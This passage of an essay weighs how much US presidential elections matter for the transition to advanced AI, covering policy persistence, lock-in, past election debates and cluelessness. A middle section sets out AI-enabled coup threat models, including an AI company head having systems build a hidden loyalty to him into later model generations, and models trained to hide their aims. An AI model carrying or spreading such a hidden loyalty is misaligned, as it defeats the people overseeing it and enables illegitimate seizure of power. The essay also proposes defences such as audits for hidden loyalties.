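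Other choices last much longer. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) describes a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff of more than 800 policies that American states have put to close referendums since 1900. Like the studies of close elections, it compares policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A century later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had failed. He estimates that winning the vote made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later.

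Many of the failed policies passed on a later attempt, mostly within the first few years or decades. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found a similar pattern in local votes on conserving land. Towns where a proposal narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than towns where one narrowly passed. This is why effective altruists who estimate the value of a political campaign often assume that winning only brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the figure should be more than ten times higher, because a large share of the failed policies never pass.

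His explanation is that attention to a subject is unusually high when a referendum takes place, and afterwards voters and politicians lose interest and leave the law as it is. He found no evidence that people changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies built up their own support. The effect was weaker for policies that directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the vote. It may also be weaker where politicians can bargain over the details, since Congress often passed a milder version of a bill that had failed.

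This suggests that some kinds of AI policy will last longer than others. A dispute over whether a company may release a dangerous model interests the press, rich companies and both parties, so a new president will probably revisit it. A little-noticed rule about who may inspect a data centre could survive for decades because nobody cares enough to repeal it. However, rapid AI progress would make many laws pointless even if they stayed in force.

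Ending a policy doesn't necessarily end its effects. A president who cancels an export licence for AI chips, for example, cannot bring back the chips that companies have already shipped. A policy can also influence who has the power to change it. Caprettini, Casaburi and Venturini (2023) found that a major land reform in Italy won the governing Christian Democrats extra votes over four decades, plausibly through patronage and local brokers.

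How long an effect needs to last depends on when the decisive choices come. If an effect loses half its strength every $h$ years, the share that remains after $T$ years is

$$2^{-T/h}.$$

Freitas-Groff estimates that a referendum's effect has a half-life of about 50 years. The effect fades more slowly later on, so the formula understates how much remains after a century. For a policy that the parties keep fighting over, suppose the half-life is four years, the length of a presidential term.

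| Time until the decisive choices | Share left with a four-year half-life | Share left with a 50-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 97% |
| 10 years | 18% | 87% |
| 30 years | 0.6% | 66% |

If the decisive choices are two years away, even a policy that the next president will revoke can have most of its effect in time to influence them. People who expect transformative AI very soon therefore need little further argument for the fourth premise, while those who expect it in 2050 need to show that the next president's AI policy will persist more like a referendum result than like the rule on abortion and foreign aid.

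### Why some moments leave longer traces

Political scientists have a theory of why the effects of choices made at certain times last longer. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen defined a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. Normally the economy, the culture, prevailing ideas and existing organisations leave leaders few options. When these constraints loosen, powerful people have more options, and their choice can start a self-reinforcing process. New constraints then develop that make the result hard to change.

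The rule of the road is a simple example of a political choice that lasted. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that in much of Europe, politicians decided which side people would drive on. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, after some years of uncertainty, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and other countries, which still drive on the right. Capoccia and Kelemen were replying to economists who had used the rule of the road to show how chance can settle things. On an island where cars have just arrived, a few drivers' reactions or a dog in the road might tip everyone towards one side, and after that nobody gains by switching.

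Anyone who calls the present a critical juncture should say what it is critical for, because a period can be critical for one institution and barely affect another. For example, the next few years might settle who controls autonomous weapons while the health system changes little.

Some sudden changes involve no critical juncture. A cause may build up steadily until it passes a threshold, and the result then arrives quickly even though nobody ever had unusual freedom to prevent it. If competition is pushing companies and states towards the same kind of AI whatever any government decides, the transition will be a tipping point of this kind, and elections will make little difference to it.

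A critical juncture can end with nothing changed. In several European democracies between the world wars, governments facing a crisis made decisions that helped prevent democracy from collapsing. Someone who studied only the democracies that fell would miss the importance of those decisions. Likewise, the present term may have been critical even if it ends without a disaster or a major reform. Allowing for this is fair to the people who called the term decisive, but it makes their claim harder to test.

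Critical junctures are easier to recognise afterwards, because by definition choices must matter more during one than before or after it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wrote in advance that humanity had come to "a critical juncture" over AI. There is good evidence that the constraints on AI policy are loose. In June 2026 American officials stretched an old export rule to cover a new kind of product, and policy as a whole had changed direction within about sixteen months of Trump's return to office. But nobody can yet observe whether choices will matter less later on. That will happen only if something makes the new arrangements hard to change, and people who study lock-in have given the most detailed account of what that might be.

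### How AI could make a result permanent

Rulers have often tried to entrench their values. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. MacAskill, who gives this example, argues that rulers have so far lacked the technology to control the future. They die, they cannot choose the next generation's values, and they cannot build institutions that will reliably pursue their goals once they are gone.

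*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. A locked-in society could therefore keep changing, but only within a narrow range of possibilities.

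To make a result permanent, a regime would first have to preserve its values or rules. MacAskill summarises how a government with no serious rival could do this. It would write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and store copies of the AGI's weights in several places. Other AGIs would change as they learn, so the government would periodically reload the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

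Storing many copies makes accidental loss extremely unlikely. Suppose the government keeps copies at ten sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces lost copies from the survivors. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. That assumes the losses are independent, which they might not be. Every copy would share any flaw in the original, and an enemy who could reach one site might be able to reach them all.

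The regime would also have to enforce its rules, which has always required many people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check on power, because machines could do the same work while obeying one person. They describe several ways a small group could use such machines to take over a country, including an established democracy.

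A head of state might acquire machines that were openly loyal to him. For example, during a confrontation with a rival power, the armed forces might buy robots to replace soldiers. As commander-in-chief, he would have a legitimate reason to want the robots to follow his orders. In the rush, their designers might train them to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first. In some situations, the robots would then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

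The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret. Once AI systems did most of the company's research, he could instruct them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, and the armed forces might eventually buy a system without knowing it was loyal to him. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 the deception was crude and easy to discover.

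A few people might also gain sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They could use it to seize control of the army's machines or quickly build their own. They would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units did not intervene.

Once in power, the new rulers could replace even the allies who helped them. Strikes would do little harm if machines ran the economy. MacAskill adds that a future dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens closely, because it could choose the values of the people and machines it created to ensure their support.

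All of this requires AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025, including AI that could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors note that researchers disagree about whether or when such AI will arrive, though many think it plausible within five or ten years. Mature democracies rarely experience coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. No country has yet replaced its army with machines, and most of that protection will remain as long as armies depend on people.

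Finally, the regime would have to be safe from outsiders, who have brought down many governments that faced no threat at home. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest, because progress would keep accelerating and a small lead could soon become decisive. If no country dominated, defence might become so much easier than attack that each could hold what it had indefinitely. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it. New inventions have also often upset established powers, but that would happen less as people ran out of important things to discover.

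A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for ten years and uses them to secure the next 20, which it then uses to secure the next 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power keeps falling from one stage to the next. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every stage. Ten stages last more than 10,000 years in total, and its chance of surviving them all is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent, but it will fall eventually. If the risk halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance that it never falls is

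$$(1-0.1)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)\cdots \approx 0.81.$$

The time of perils has the same mathematical structure.

MacAskill estimates that what happens this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future turns out to be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, not a calculation, and it covers the whole century rather than one presidential term.

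### Competition, drift and the number of steps

Hanson had already criticised an earlier version of this argument, in MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. His Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that living for ever does not enable anyone to take over the world. He can easily imagine many immortals competing with each other, as bacteria do, and until recently biologists thought bacteria were immortal. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to producing a permanent ruler, where a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined. He has long doubted that this will happen.

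This objection weakens the argument about permanence more than the argument about coups. Davidson and his co-authors see a serious risk of a coup even if several companies have similar AI, though the risk is higher if there is only one leading project. But a coup in one country would lock in the world's future only if that country also dominated its rivals or stayed safe from them indefinitely, and Hanson reasonably asks how it would do either.

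Hanson also doubts that values would stay fixed. Firms, cities and nations can last much longer than their members, but their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age as people do, but programmers keep altering it, and it tends to stop working properly if they don't. A defender of lock-in can reply that organisations change largely because their members do, and that founders have never been able to come back and check on their successors.

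This reply works less well when the world has changed. An AGI stored in 2040 would know nothing about technologies invented in 2240. It would have to learn about them before it could apply the constitution to them, and what it learned might change how it understood the constitution. The government could limit this drift by starting every check from the same stored original, so that errors don't build up between checks. But two copies of the original might still reach different conclusions if they learned from different information.

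Attempts to prevent lock-in carry their own danger. In his book, MacAskill favoured institutions strong enough to keep any one ideology from winning while humanity thought carefully about its values. Hanson warned that such institutions could themselves become the permanent central power that MacAskill feared. Similarly, if a government put all advanced AI development into one national project, the technology might be easier to secure, but fewer people would control it. Davidson and his co-authors advise against such a project unless governments need it to reduce other risks.

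A particular election could lead to permanent rule only through a series of six steps. The winner must be in office when sufficiently powerful AI arrives, be willing to seize power illegally, obtain machines that will obey him, and overcome Congress, the courts and the armed forces. His regime must then dominate or hold off foreign powers, and keep control through every later stage. If each step has a 30 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a 0.07 per cent chance. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the figure is 1.6 per cent. The figure for the other candidate may be similar, and again only the difference between the two counts.

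But the later steps could become quite likely once the earlier ones succeed. Someone with exclusive access to superhuman hacking and strategy could use both against courts, generals and foreign governments.

A president can also affect the chance that somebody else seizes power. He can have the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, require independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and prevent any single person from commanding enough military machines to stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures like these and believe they could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. They accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. But some are hard for one person to remove, and leaders may never think seriously about a coup unless they see a clear opportunity.

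### A test for permanence

We can judge how long an effect of an election would last by asking whether the losing party could undo it if it won the next presidential election and majorities in both houses of Congress.

An outcome is reversible if the new president could undo both the decision and its main effects within weeks. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models was reversible, because Commerce lifted the restrictions within three weeks and customers got the models back. A reversible outcome deserves extra weight only if the decisive choices come before anyone reverses it.

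An outcome may last for decades if undoing it would require new laws, long court cases, the agreement of other countries, or more attention than a later government could spare. In March 2026, for example, the White House requested a federal law that would override state AI rules. A later Congress could repeal such a law, but a minority of senators could block the repeal, and by then companies would have built their businesses around the law and most voters might have forgotten it.

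An outcome could become permanent if it kept the losing party from winning the next election, or from governing after it had won. For example, an order could require military robots to obey the president personally, even when he breaks the law. A successor could cancel that order while most soldiers were still human, but might never get the chance once robots had replaced them.

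## Decide which outcome is better

A voter could accept the first four premises and still have no idea whom to vote for. Raising the stakes a thousandfold multiplies the benefit of a good choice and the harm of a mistake by a thousand, but it does not make the voter more likely to choose well. It only gives the voter a reason to work harder to find out which candidate is better.

In 2016 and 2024, people who worried about human extinction and discussed it on the same websites disagreed about whether Donald Trump would make it more likely. They argued in more detail than most campaigners do, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions.

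### Trump or Clinton in 2016

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, and the blogger Scott Alexander both endorsed Hillary Clinton. According to *Yudkowsky vs Trump*, a third party's summary of their reasoning, posted after the vote, both made an argument about variance, or how widely the possible results are spread. Trump promised to upset the existing order, so his presidency could turn out in many ways. Yudkowsky and Alexander thought most large departures from the status quo would be disasters, because peace and prosperity depend on many things going right at once. Some voters instead saw his presidency as a gamble with roughly even odds.

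*Eliezer Yudkowsky on Politics* (Messerly, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with an old microwave. People who think life is good by default, and that some malign force has made it worse, will want to hit the microwave to knock the faulty part back into place. Yudkowsky thought electing Trump was more like rearranging the circuits at random, which nearly always makes a microwave worse. He cited Venezuela as a promising country that declined quickly after it elected an impulsive populist. He saw the same pattern in AI, where a machine would turn out badly if its goals were chosen at random, or if its makers tried to get them right but made a mistake.

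The argument is easy to put in numbers. If a large change is good with probability $g$, a good change gains $G$ and a bad one loses $L$, the gamble pays only if

$$gG > (1-g)L.$$

If nine large changes in ten are bad, a good one has to gain more than nine times what a bad one loses.

However, this assumes that the status quo is worth protecting. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the transition under a steady president, while an erratic one would either raise it to 95 per cent or cut it to 60, with even odds. The average under the erratic president is 77.5 per cent, which is worse. But when the chance of survival is already very low, there is more room for improvement than for further loss. If the steady president offers only a 10 per cent chance, and the erratic one would either cut it to 5 per cent or raise it to 40, again with even odds, the average under the erratic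 president is 22.5 per cent, more than double.

Yudkowsky was mainly thinking about nuclear war, which the world had avoided for seventy years. He has since argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. Someone who believes that has much less reason to protect the status quo in AI policy, and may prefer a president willing to change it. The change would still have to be an improvement, and Yudkowsky's point about microwaves is a reason to doubt that this would happen by luck.

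Yudkowsky also worried specifically about competence. Taking part in a diplomatic simulation had convinced him that, behind the public show of politics, officials do difficult and serious work to prevent wars. He thought the fifty Republican security advisers who signed a letter against Trump in August 2016 were the people who understood this work. *2016 election endorsements and decisions* (2016) makes a related argument that uncertainty about which countries the great powers would defend contributed to both world wars. On this view, Trump's remarks about NATO were dangerous even if he would have defended Poland. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Trump* was unsure, because other governments might stop believing a president who talks loosely.

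Belfield (2016) made the fullest case of this kind in *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, ten days after the election. He defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills a tenth of the world's people or does similar damage. He expected Trump to increase international tension and encourage authoritarian rulers, which would raise the risk from nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and new technologies. He accepted that he might be wrong about Trump, but argued that people have to act on the risk as they perceive it. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they were right to check even though the risk turned out to be negligible.

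Trump's defenders thought Clinton was more dangerous on the most important question, the risk of nuclear war. They thought only a nuclear war could destroy the United States, and Russia was the most likely opponent. Clinton had a hostile relationship with Vladimir Putin and favoured a no-fly zone over parts of Syria, where Russian aircraft were operating. In September 2016 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Joseph Dunford, told senators that controlling all of Syria's airspace would require a war with Syria and Russia. Clinton said she would negotiate the zone with the Russians first. Trump wanted better relations with Putin and disliked foreign intervention, so his supporters expected fewer confrontations.

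Belfield rejected this argument because he thought that concessions to expansionist dictatorships would embolden them, and that Trump had a history in business of breaking deals and seeking revenge as well as making deals. Others replied that most of the danger falls outside any one presidency. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, a president who halves it for four years cuts the total risk by about one percentage point. If he also weakens the limits on later presidents, and this raises the yearly chance to 0.53 per cent between eight and fifty years from now, the added risk roughly cancels the gain.

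Some of the disagreement was about values. One Trump supporter wrote that Clinton would probably do more for the prosperity of the world, but that he and his allies wanted prosperity for Americans. He accused Yudkowsky of treating them as people who were bad at achieving Yudkowsky's goals, when they were good at achieving their own. Another right-wing commenter disagreed, saying he cared about the whole world but had different views about how to help it. Such differences in values matter less for extinction than for trade or migration, because a nuclear war would defeat both men's aims.

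### Harris or Trump in 2024

By 2024 AI had become the main concern. That autumn a group of volunteers, many from AI safety circles, published a case for Kamala Harris. They rated the two candidates on twelve qualities they would want in a leader as powerful AI arrives.

| Their rating | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Strongly favours Harris | Recognising good arguments; respect for democratic norms; not being driven by power |
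| Moderately favours Harris | Listening to advisers who worry about AI; general competence; caution |
| Slightly favours Harris | Adapting to new circumstances; international negotiation |
| Unclear | Appreciation of the risks of AI |
| Slightly favours Trump | Not hampering companies unnecessarily |
| Moderately favours Trump | Willingness to take unusual action; carrying out projects |

Harris had helped obtain voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023. She had said that AI might endanger humanity's existence, though she usually talked about present harms such as biased algorithms and faked images. Trump had also voiced some concern about AI, but he had promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and some of his prominent donors opposed AI regulation. The group gave more weight to character than to policy. They thought Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election and his apparent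 desire for power all but disqualified him from overseeing a technology that could give one person so much power.

The group had much more evidence about Trump than about Harris. Trump had been president for four years, and several of his former advisers had described him harshly after leaving. Harris had never run a government, so the group mostly assumed she would act like Biden. An unknown candidate can look safer than a familiar one because nobody has yet seen her make serious mistakes in that office. But Trump really had made serious mistakes, so the comparison still had some value.

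The economist Samuel Hammond made the opposite case. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* reviewed it, along with two others, in April 2025. Hammond asked readers to set aside their social circle's distaste for Trump and compare results. He expected Trump to be better for growth and innovation, pointing to Operation Warp Speed, the programme that produced covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. He also expected Harris to discourage drug research by controlling prices.

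Hammond's argument about AI relied on a theory of the two parties. Political scientists have described the Democrats as a coalition of social groups that each want specific benefits, and the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement. The worst risks of AI are still mostly theoretical, so no large group of voters has suffered from them and organised to demand action. Hammond inferred that a party moved by ideas could respond sooner. He again cited vaccines. In September 2019, Trump's economic advisers published a report on producing vaccines faster in a pandemic, although no lobby had asked for one. Hammond had also served on the AI committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and reported that its members took artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks seriously. He also thought that if the first country to build AGI might gain a decisive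 advantage, that country should be the United States rather than China.

Critics replied that an ideological party could just as easily embrace deregulation, which some of Trump's donors were promoting. They also thought the argument about China would encourage both countries to hurry. Several said that Hammond had made a case for an ordinary Republican, while Trump was leading his party away from many of the policies Hammond liked. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* similarly concludes that such arguments underestimated how much Trump himself mattered compared with his party's habits.

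The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered the argument about democracy more directly. He thought the left threatened free institutions, because universities, agencies and media organisations had come to share one outlook and officials had pressed social media companies to remove opinions they disliked. He hoped that a new elite from Silicon Valley would break this up. Some of Trump's opponents agreed with part of his diagnosis, but thought that trying to overturn an election broke a clear rule on which everything else depends, and that voters should punish it before turning to subtler abuses.

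### Democratic control and Taiwan

Two readers of the case for Harris disputed its view of what would lower the risk from AI. One doubted that the health of American democracy had much to do with extinction. Another argued that weaker democracy might even help, because a government that wanted to slow AI would have to persuade fewer people, and the rich and powerful don't want AI to kill their children either. He compared AI with petrol, which European governments tax heavily but American politicians don't, for fear of angering drivers. Voters who came to depend on AI products might resist limits on them in the same way.

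A ruler who can stop a technology without asking anyone can also speed it up. The Soviet Union, which did not answer to voters, secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Democratic publics have sometimes forced governments to abandon technologies, as Germans did with nuclear power. American voters in both parties say they are more worried than excited about AI, so stronger democratic control would probably push towards caution at present.

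The answer also depends on which disaster one fears most. An autocrat who understood the danger could be useful if the main risk is that AI escapes everyone's control, but would be a threat if the main risk is that somebody uses obedient AI to rule forever. The commenter who preferred weaker democracy accepted that the second disaster was possible but thought it much less likely than extinction. The writer who made the case for Harris replied to such doubts that whoever oversees the arrival of powerful AI will greatly influence how people use it, so that person's values and appetite for power matter whichever disaster is likelier.

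Harris's backers thought she would deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan better than Trump, whose commitment to the island was less clear. One reader asked whether an invasion might reduce the risk from AI by destroying the factories that make most of the best AI chips and so delaying the technology. Another pointed out that wartime governments can do things politically impossible in peacetime. The American government took over the railways in the First World War, and might similarly take control of AI companies.

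But war has often sped up dangerous technology. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years because its leaders feared that Germany would get one first. An invasion would also leave millions of chips running in American and Chinese data centres, and both governments would want to use them for military research. They would have little reason to trust each other to keep an agreement to slow down. A war between two nuclear powers could also become a catastrophe even without AI. These reasons to prevent an invasion seem stronger than the possible delay as a reason to welcome one, though someone who expected AI to kill everyone within five years might weigh them differently.

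### What events have shown

Trump's first-term record is weak evidence about whether he raised the risk of nuclear war, though his defenders can reasonably cite it. He ordered missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 without starting a war with Russia. He threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in August 2017 and met its leader the following June. No nuclear war occurred, and the full Russian invasion of Ukraine came in 2022, under Biden. Suppose a person in 2016 thought it equally likely that Trump would raise the chance of nuclear war during his term from 1 to 3 per cent or leave it at 1 per cent. After four years without a nuclear war, the probability of the first possibility falls only from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

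Predictions about institutions are easier to check. *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk* lists an attempt to undermine free and fair elections as a sign that a president is subverting democracy, but also expresses doubt that Trump would want a dictatorship. After losing in 2020, Trump pressed state officials and Vice President Mike Pence to set aside the results in states he had lost, and they refused. Yudkowsky had warned, in the posts that Messerly quotes, that the people who are supposed to stop bad things from happening would not do so, but on that occasion Pence and the officials did.

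The 2024 predictions cover a term with more than two years left. The table lists some that can already be partly checked against events.

| Prediction | Events to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harris's backers: Trump would revoke Biden's AI order at once | He revoked it on his first day |
| Harris's backers: Elon Musk would lose favour with Trump | They quarrelled in public in June 2025, soon after Musk left the government |
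| Harris's backers: relations with China would probably be worse under Trump | A tariff war in 2025, then an agreement on an AI dialogue in September 2026 |
| Hammond: Trump would try to undo controls on drug prices | In May 2025 he ordered officials to seek prices as low as the lowest in comparable countries |
| Hammond: Trump would improve tax incentives for research | A July 2025 law lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately |
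| Hammond: Trump would welcome more skilled immigrants | In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers |

Hammond also expected a second Trump term to repeat the success of Operation Warp Speed. In August 2025 Trump's health department cancelled about $500 million worth of mRNA vaccine projects, the kind of vaccine that the programme had made famous. Harris's backers had warned about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who made that decision, but they did not foresee that Trump's government would eventually restrict AI companies more forcefully than Biden's had. In April 2025 Hammond still held that it was "too soon to tell", according to *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*. That is still a fair answer on AI after the reversal of 2026.

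Nobody can observe how a losing candidate would have governed. When someone asked a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Trump* whether the storming of the Capitol in January 2021 had changed his mind, he answered that judging the 2016 choice would require comparing Trump's actual record with an imaginary four years of Hillary Clinton, including her handling of covid-19 and Russia. Harris might have reached a stronger agreement with Xi Jinping or none at all, and no one can say whether AI companies would have slowed down in 2026 if she had been president. Even when events prove a prediction about the winner wrong, they don't by themselves show that the loser would have done better.

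### When unknown effects cancel

Any election has countless effects that nobody can foresee. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explained when this should trouble people. Suppose someone helps an old woman across the road. A driver waits a few seconds, gets home slightly later, and conceives a different child than he otherwise would have. That child's descendants may include a tyrant or a great scientist. Over the centuries, these effects will probably be far larger than the benefit to the old woman.

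But the helper has no more reason to expect a tyrant from helping than from walking on. For every way in which helping might lead to disaster, there is an equally likely way in which not helping might do so. The unknown effects therefore cancel in the calculation of expected value, although they will not cancel in fact. If $d$ is the difference in foreseeable value between two acts and $u$ is the difference in unforeseeable value, then

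$$E(d+u) = d + E(u) = d,$$

because $E(u)$ is zero. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks that it is no obstacle to choosing well. A change of president also alters who meets whom and which children are born, and voters can ignore this for the same reason.

Greaves says that complex cluelessness arises when people have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is paying for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations in several predictable ways. Because these effects have definite causes and go in different directions, people can't just assume that they cancel out.

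In the argument over Taiwan, there are specific reasons to think that a chip shortage would make AI safer and specific reasons to think that a war would make it more dangerous. These reasons are hard to weigh, but a voter who simply assigned equal probabilities to the two outcomes would be ignoring them.

Some philosophers reply that a rational person always assigns a definite probability to each possibility, even if it is hard to state. On this view, someone who thinks candidate A has a 51 per cent chance of being better should prefer A. But another equally careful person could settle on 49 per cent, and neither could explain why their own figure was more accurate than the other's.

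Others allow a person to hold a range of probabilities. Suppose a voter can say only that the probability that A is better for the transition is between 40 and 70 per cent. The expected value of A's victory then ranges from a loss of 20 per cent of the full stakes to a gain of 40 per cent. On the usual version of this view, neither choice is required, because some of the acceptable probabilities favour A and others favour B.

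Ordinary effects, such as those on taxes and healthcare, do not settle the choice by themselves. Suppose they favour A by an amount equal to 1 per cent of the stakes. The range then runs from a loss of 19 per cent to a gain of 41 per cent, so it still includes zero. To vote on ordinary effects, the voter also needs a principle that allows people to set aside effects they cannot assess. That principle is sensible in daily life, but a voter who relies on it here can no longer use the transition as a reason to choose A.

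Cluelessness is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. The long-run effects of a tax reform depend on centuries of other people's decisions. A president's effect on whether a nuclear war starts next year involves far fewer steps, and if the war killed everyone, no later event could reverse the result. Voters can therefore have reasonable opinions about which candidate is less likely to cause a disaster during the term, even though they are clueless about whose values would make a better civilisation in the year 3000. Measures against a disaster may still have both good and bad side effects. For example, a president might reduce the danger of war by building up an arsenal that a worse successor later inherits.

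### What voters can still compare

The record since 2016 suggests that specific promises, such as the repeal of Biden's AI order, are a good guide to a president's first weeks, but that broader expectations about a party's principles are a poor one. Hammond had good reason to expect a Republican to oppose price controls on drugs, since Republicans usually had, but Trump wanted lower prices.

Advisers are useful evidence only if they stay and the president listens to them. Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy encouraged some technologists to support Trump in 2024, but Ramaswamy left the government's new efficiency office almost immediately and Musk followed within months. Advisers are stronger evidence if they have worked with a candidate for years, or if the candidate has followed their views even when that hurt the candidate politically. It also matters whether subordinates can say no to the president.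 People who expected Trump's staff to restrain him in his second term were relying on his first, when his economic adviser Gary Cohn reportedly took trade documents off his desk to keep him from signing them. *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* found no sign of similar restraint three months into the second.

How a politician handled past crises is better evidence than speeches, but it usually supports more than one conclusion. During Covid-19 in 2020, Trump's government produced vaccines unusually fast, while he repeatedly made false or misleading statements about the disease. The vaccines might matter more to a voter who expects AI to need a huge emergency programme, and the statements to one who thinks the hard part will be recognising the danger early. Harris had not handled a crisis that large, so everyone should have considered a wider range of possibilities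 for her, both better and worse.

If the danger is that somebody seizes permanent power, the most relevant trait in a politician is probably willingness to accept limits. The best evidence is what the politician did after losing an election, a court case or a vote they cared about. Trump's conduct after the 2020 election counts heavily against him. The same standard applies to Democrats, and voters could fairly ask about the interest Harris and her allies had shown in adding justices to the Supreme Court, or about officials' pressure on social media companies. These examples are not equally serious, but voters need to look for examples on both sides to judge how serious each side's are.

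### When every consideration agrees

In 2024, Harris's backers rated the candidates' qualities and also compared them on AI, pandemics, global health, climate change, nuclear risk, farm animals and foreign policy. They preferred Harris on all seven subjects. Hammond discussed medical innovation, housing and taxes, science and birth rates, immigration, and AI, and he preferred Trump on all five. Neither list is unreasonable, but they have little in common besides AI and vaccines. Much of the disagreement came from which subjects each side chose to compare.

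The better candidate is also unlikely to be better in every area. If they have a 70 per cent chance of being better in each of seven areas, independently of the others, their chance of being better in all seven is $0.7^7$, or 8 per cent. The true chance is higher because the areas are connected. For example, a president who ignores scientific advice on pandemics may well ignore it on climate change. Some candidates are worse at almost everything, but someone who finds seven arguments for one side and none for the other should at least check how they came to consider those seven.

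Concessions are more convincing when they could have changed the conclusion. Harris's backers gave Trump an advantage on three qualities, but they also regarded his faults as practically disqualifying, so those ratings could hardly have changed their choice. Hammond called immigration the hardest area for his case, then suggested that only Trump could repair the system, as only Nixon could go to China. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, made concessions that fit his conclusion less neatly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?* (2024), he agreed with the Trump supporters he interviewed on several AI-related issues, including the need for more nuclear power plants. He still opposed Trump, and The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Trump and the Future of AI* (2024) lists relations with China and Trump's approach to leadership among his reasons.

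A related warning sign is judging the same trait differently depending on which candidate has it. Unpredictability, for example, can frighten allies or deter enemies. A voter who calls it reckless in one candidate and shrewd in another should say what difference in the circumstances explains the change. A quick test is to swap the candidates' names and see whether the judgment changes. The test works best on a specific episode, such as a threat against a nuclear-armed state.

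It also helps to decide in advance what event would change one's mind. The writer Richard Hanania supported Trump in 2024 because he expected Republicans to be better for markets, and he predicted that tariffs would rise only modestly. He opened a prediction market on whether the average tariff would reach 6 per cent in any quarter of 2025, and on election day traders put the chance at 35 per cent. Trump announced far higher tariffs the following April, and Hanania wrote that month that voting for him had been a mistake.

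## Put a number on the extra weight

A voter can turn the five premises into a rough estimate of how much an election changes existential risk. The estimate needs four numbers:

- $p$, the probability that the decisive choices fall within the term's reach
- $d$, the difference the result then makes to the probability of an existential catastrophe
- $k$, the probability that nobody undoes this difference before it matters
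- $s$, the probability that the voter has correctly judged which candidate is better.

If the voter's candidate wins, the expected reduction in risk is

$$R = p \times d \times k \times (2s-1).$$

The last factor allows for mistakes, as $p_5$ did in the chain of premises. With probability $s$ the voter is right and the risk falls by $d$. With probability $1-s$ the voter is wrong and it rises by $d$. The average is

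$$s \times d - (1-s) \times d = (2s-1)d.$$

The voter keeps all of $d$ at $s = 1$ and none of it at $s = 0.5$. In 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, Robert Wiblin likewise counts being 75 per cent confident as half as valuable as being certain.

The factor is negative when $s$ is below 0.5. Voters act on such an $s$ only when they misjudge their own reliability, because someone who knew theirs was 0.4 could switch candidates and have 0.6. A voter who thinks $s$ is 0.7, when it is really 0.45, expects to gain 40 per cent of $d$ but on average loses 10 per cent of it.

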